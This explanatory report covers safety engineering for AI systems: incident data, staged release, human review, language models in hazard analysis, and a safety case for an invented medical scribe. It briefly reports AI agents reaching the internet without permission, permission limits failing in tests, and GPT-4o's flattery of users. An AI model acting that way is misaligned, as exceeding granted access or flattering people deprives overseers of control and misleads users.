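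Incidents are still a poor guide to priorities if used alone. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared security experts' ranking of language-model risks with a large collection of incidents. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of about 0.20, and may have been no better than chance. The paper attributes this partly to the incident data, which omit unreported events and lag behind threats that experts already expect.

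People also can't learn from the loop until a failure has happened. Sharing reports shortens the wait. If a fault harms one patient every ten years in an average hospital, 100 hospitals that pool their reports will see a case about every five weeks. But pooling doesn't help when the first case could kill thousands of people, because such an incident is unacceptable even if people learn from it.

Developers who want to prevent catastrophes therefore have to learn from milder events that might precede them. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) warns that even aviation's voluntary reports favour hazards that people noticed and survived. Some catastrophes may have no milder version, or none that anyone recognises. When a milder event does occur, as when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May 2026, the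 developer has to respond to the harm it could have caused as well as the small harm it did cause.

### Controls that need no list

Other controls, such as narrow permissions, can work even when nobody has predicted the failure. Narrow permissions protect only if the limits hold, and they did not hold in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A second barrier helps much less if the same mistake can disable both. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000. But if a configuration error also switches both off once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together about once in 900. Making either barrier stronger would then barely help, so the team should look for whatever the two have in common.

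Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. Suppose an update makes 2 per cent of a scribe's notes faulty, 1,000 practices each produce 100 notes a day, and the manufacturer discovers the fault after three days. Releasing the update to every practice would produce 6,000 faulty notes, while releasing it to ten practices first would produce 60. The benefit is smaller if the manufacturer reacts only after a certain number of complaints, because ten practices would take longer to make that many. A fault that affects one note in 100,000 would probably not appear in the ten practices' 3,000 notes.

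Würzburg limited its first year to treatments in the pelvis, which avoided parts of the body where large differences in density make the software's dose calculations less reliable. But a good first year in the pelvis showed little about treating the chest, and Wegener and colleagues expect new risks to emerge as they extend the treatment. A trial stage can also fail because people measure the wrong thing, as happened in OpenAI's trial of the over-agreeable GPT-4o.

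Human review can catch errors that nobody predicted, as the routine checks in Würzburg did, but it has gaps even where staff are careful. At Massachusetts General, the team judged that existing checks would detect 52 per cent of the unsafe control actions, might detect another 29 per cent and were unlikely to detect the remaining 19 per cent. Many of the actions that were hardest to detect involved someone not looking at information at all.

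Adding a person to an AI system does not guarantee better results than either would get alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85 per cent of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision-making tasks. People presumably overrule some good answers and accept some bad ones. Human review is therefore worth having, but it is a weak last defence because clinicians rely too much on the drafts they review.

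The ability to stop a system and return to an earlier version limits how long a fault lasts. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version, but this could not undo the conversations people had already had. Likewise, a medical practice that returns to an older version of its AI scribe will still have the faulty notes in its records. It can find them only if it recorded which version wrote each note.

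Going back to the old method can also become harder with time. In Würzburg, the machine occasionally failed to calculate a new plan, and staff could use the original one instead. But daily adjustment lets doctors treat a narrower margin around the tumour, and once they do, the original plan may miss part of the target. Similarly, if a practice shortens its appointments because the scribe saves time, its doctors may no longer have time to write notes by hand when the scribe is off. A team that relies on being able to switch a system off should practise doing so.

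### Asking a language model

Language models can produce a long list of possible hazards within minutes, and some of their suggestions are useful. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested this on software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the software twice and found 68 and 290 failure modes. Team members now asked four language models for more:

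| Suggestions from the models | Number |
|---|---|
| All suggestions | 190 |
| Irrelevant or not meaningful | 44 |
| Duplicates | 67 |
| New failure modes | 79 |
| New failure modes that experts scored as high risk | 3 |

All three high-risk suggestions concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked one, staff skip their own check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa considered the danger real in principle but said their own procedures made it unlikely.

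The result is encouraging but has limits. The earlier analysis had already listed omitted checks, and Nair and colleagues count the new entry as different because its cause is different. They also did not have a new group of experts search for the same amount of time, so any second search might have found some of the 79. The models were poor at setting priorities. Their average risk priority number was 110, three times the experts' 36, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect.

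Models that work alone have done worse. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and another systems-based analysis, and found that neither model reasoned about the system as a whole. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on a hazard and operability study, which applies words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each part of an industrial process. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios made sense, and most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures.

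Newer models have replaced many of those in such tests, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had an STPA tool analyse its own design using different models. An automatic search for key phrases found that a strong pair of models recovered 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers were looking for, while a weaker pair recovered 15.

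Their tool also prevents one common kind of oversight by having software create an empty entry for each of STPA's four questions about every control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the model decides what to include in the control structure, and if it leaves out the manufacturer, the software won't create entries for the manufacturer's decisions. Across models from five companies, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a long list isn't necessarily complete.

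Models may also miss the same hazards as the people whose writing they were trained on. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their AI models. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. Rao and colleagues then compared the remaining risks, and a large collection of risks named by researchers, with 869 reported incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents but were underrepresented in both sets of risks, probably because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Some tools already use model cards to suggest risks, and could easily underrepresent the same ones.

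Another danger is that people will stop searching for hazards themselves. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an engineer who reads an AI's list first tends to think within its categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard the AI left out. Managers may also allow less time for the analysis once they see how quickly the AI produces a draft.

An invented example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which a model finds 40 and an expert working alone finds 60. If they work separately and their chances of finding each hazard are independent, the expert finds 60 per cent of the 60 hazards the model missed, or 36, which brings the total to 76. If reading the model's list first halves the expert's chance of finding the others, the expert adds only 18, and the total is 58, two fewer than the expert would have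 found alone.

Siddique's paper is theoretical, and the size of this effect on hazard analysis is unknown. The paper estimates, without measuring, that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking. It cites related evidence from an experiment with 758 consultants, in which those who used AI on a task beyond its ability performed 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. Whatever the size of the effect, a team can take a precaution with little effort by writing its own list first, then asking the model what is missing.

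### Saying what the log leaves out

Even after all this, some hazards will remain unlisted, and the safety case should say so. It can name the uses that the team excluded, the assumptions behind its controls and, as ISO 21448 requires for cars, an estimate of the remaining unknown risk. It should also state in advance which observations would make the team reopen its argument. For the invented scribe, that part of the safety case might look like this:

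| What the log does not cover | What the practice relies on | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in other languages | A language check that switches the scribe off | The scribe writes a note from such a consultation |
| Kinds of error that have not yet appeared | A sample suggesting that they make up 3 per cent of errors | At least 12 unlisted errors in the next sample of 200 |
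| Faults in later versions | Tests of the current version | The manufacturer changes the model or its instructions |
| Errors that clinicians fail to notice | Careful review of each draft | Clinicians miss more than a fifth of the errors planted in a test |
| Harm through the prescribing system | The scribe has no access to it | Any sign of access, even if nothing happened |

The threshold of 12 is a compromise, because a lower one would detect an increase sooner but cause more false alarms. If 3 per cent of errors are still of unlisted kinds, a sample of 200 errors will contain six of them on average, and chance alone will produce 12 or more in about one sample in 50. If the share has doubled to 6 per cent, about half of all samples will reach the threshold. If the scribe makes two errors in every five notes, someone has to check about 500 notes to find 200 errors, which takes about 42 hours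 at five minutes a note. Practices that use the same version of the scribe could share the work.

The observations in the table call for different responses. If the scribe reaches the prescribing system, the practice should switch it off immediately, because the team never analysed what it could do there. If unlisted errors increase, the practice might keep using the scribe with extra checks while it investigates. Before a planned update goes live, the practice can repeat its tests on the new version. The safety case has to name the person who decides in each situation, and that person needs the authority to withdraw the scribe even when the practice is busy.

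People under pressure may still find reasons to ignore a threshold they set themselves. A practice could copy a small safeguard from Tetteh and colleagues' tool, which blocks a report from going out if its hazard analysis contains unresolved errors. An engineer can override the block, but only after writing down why.
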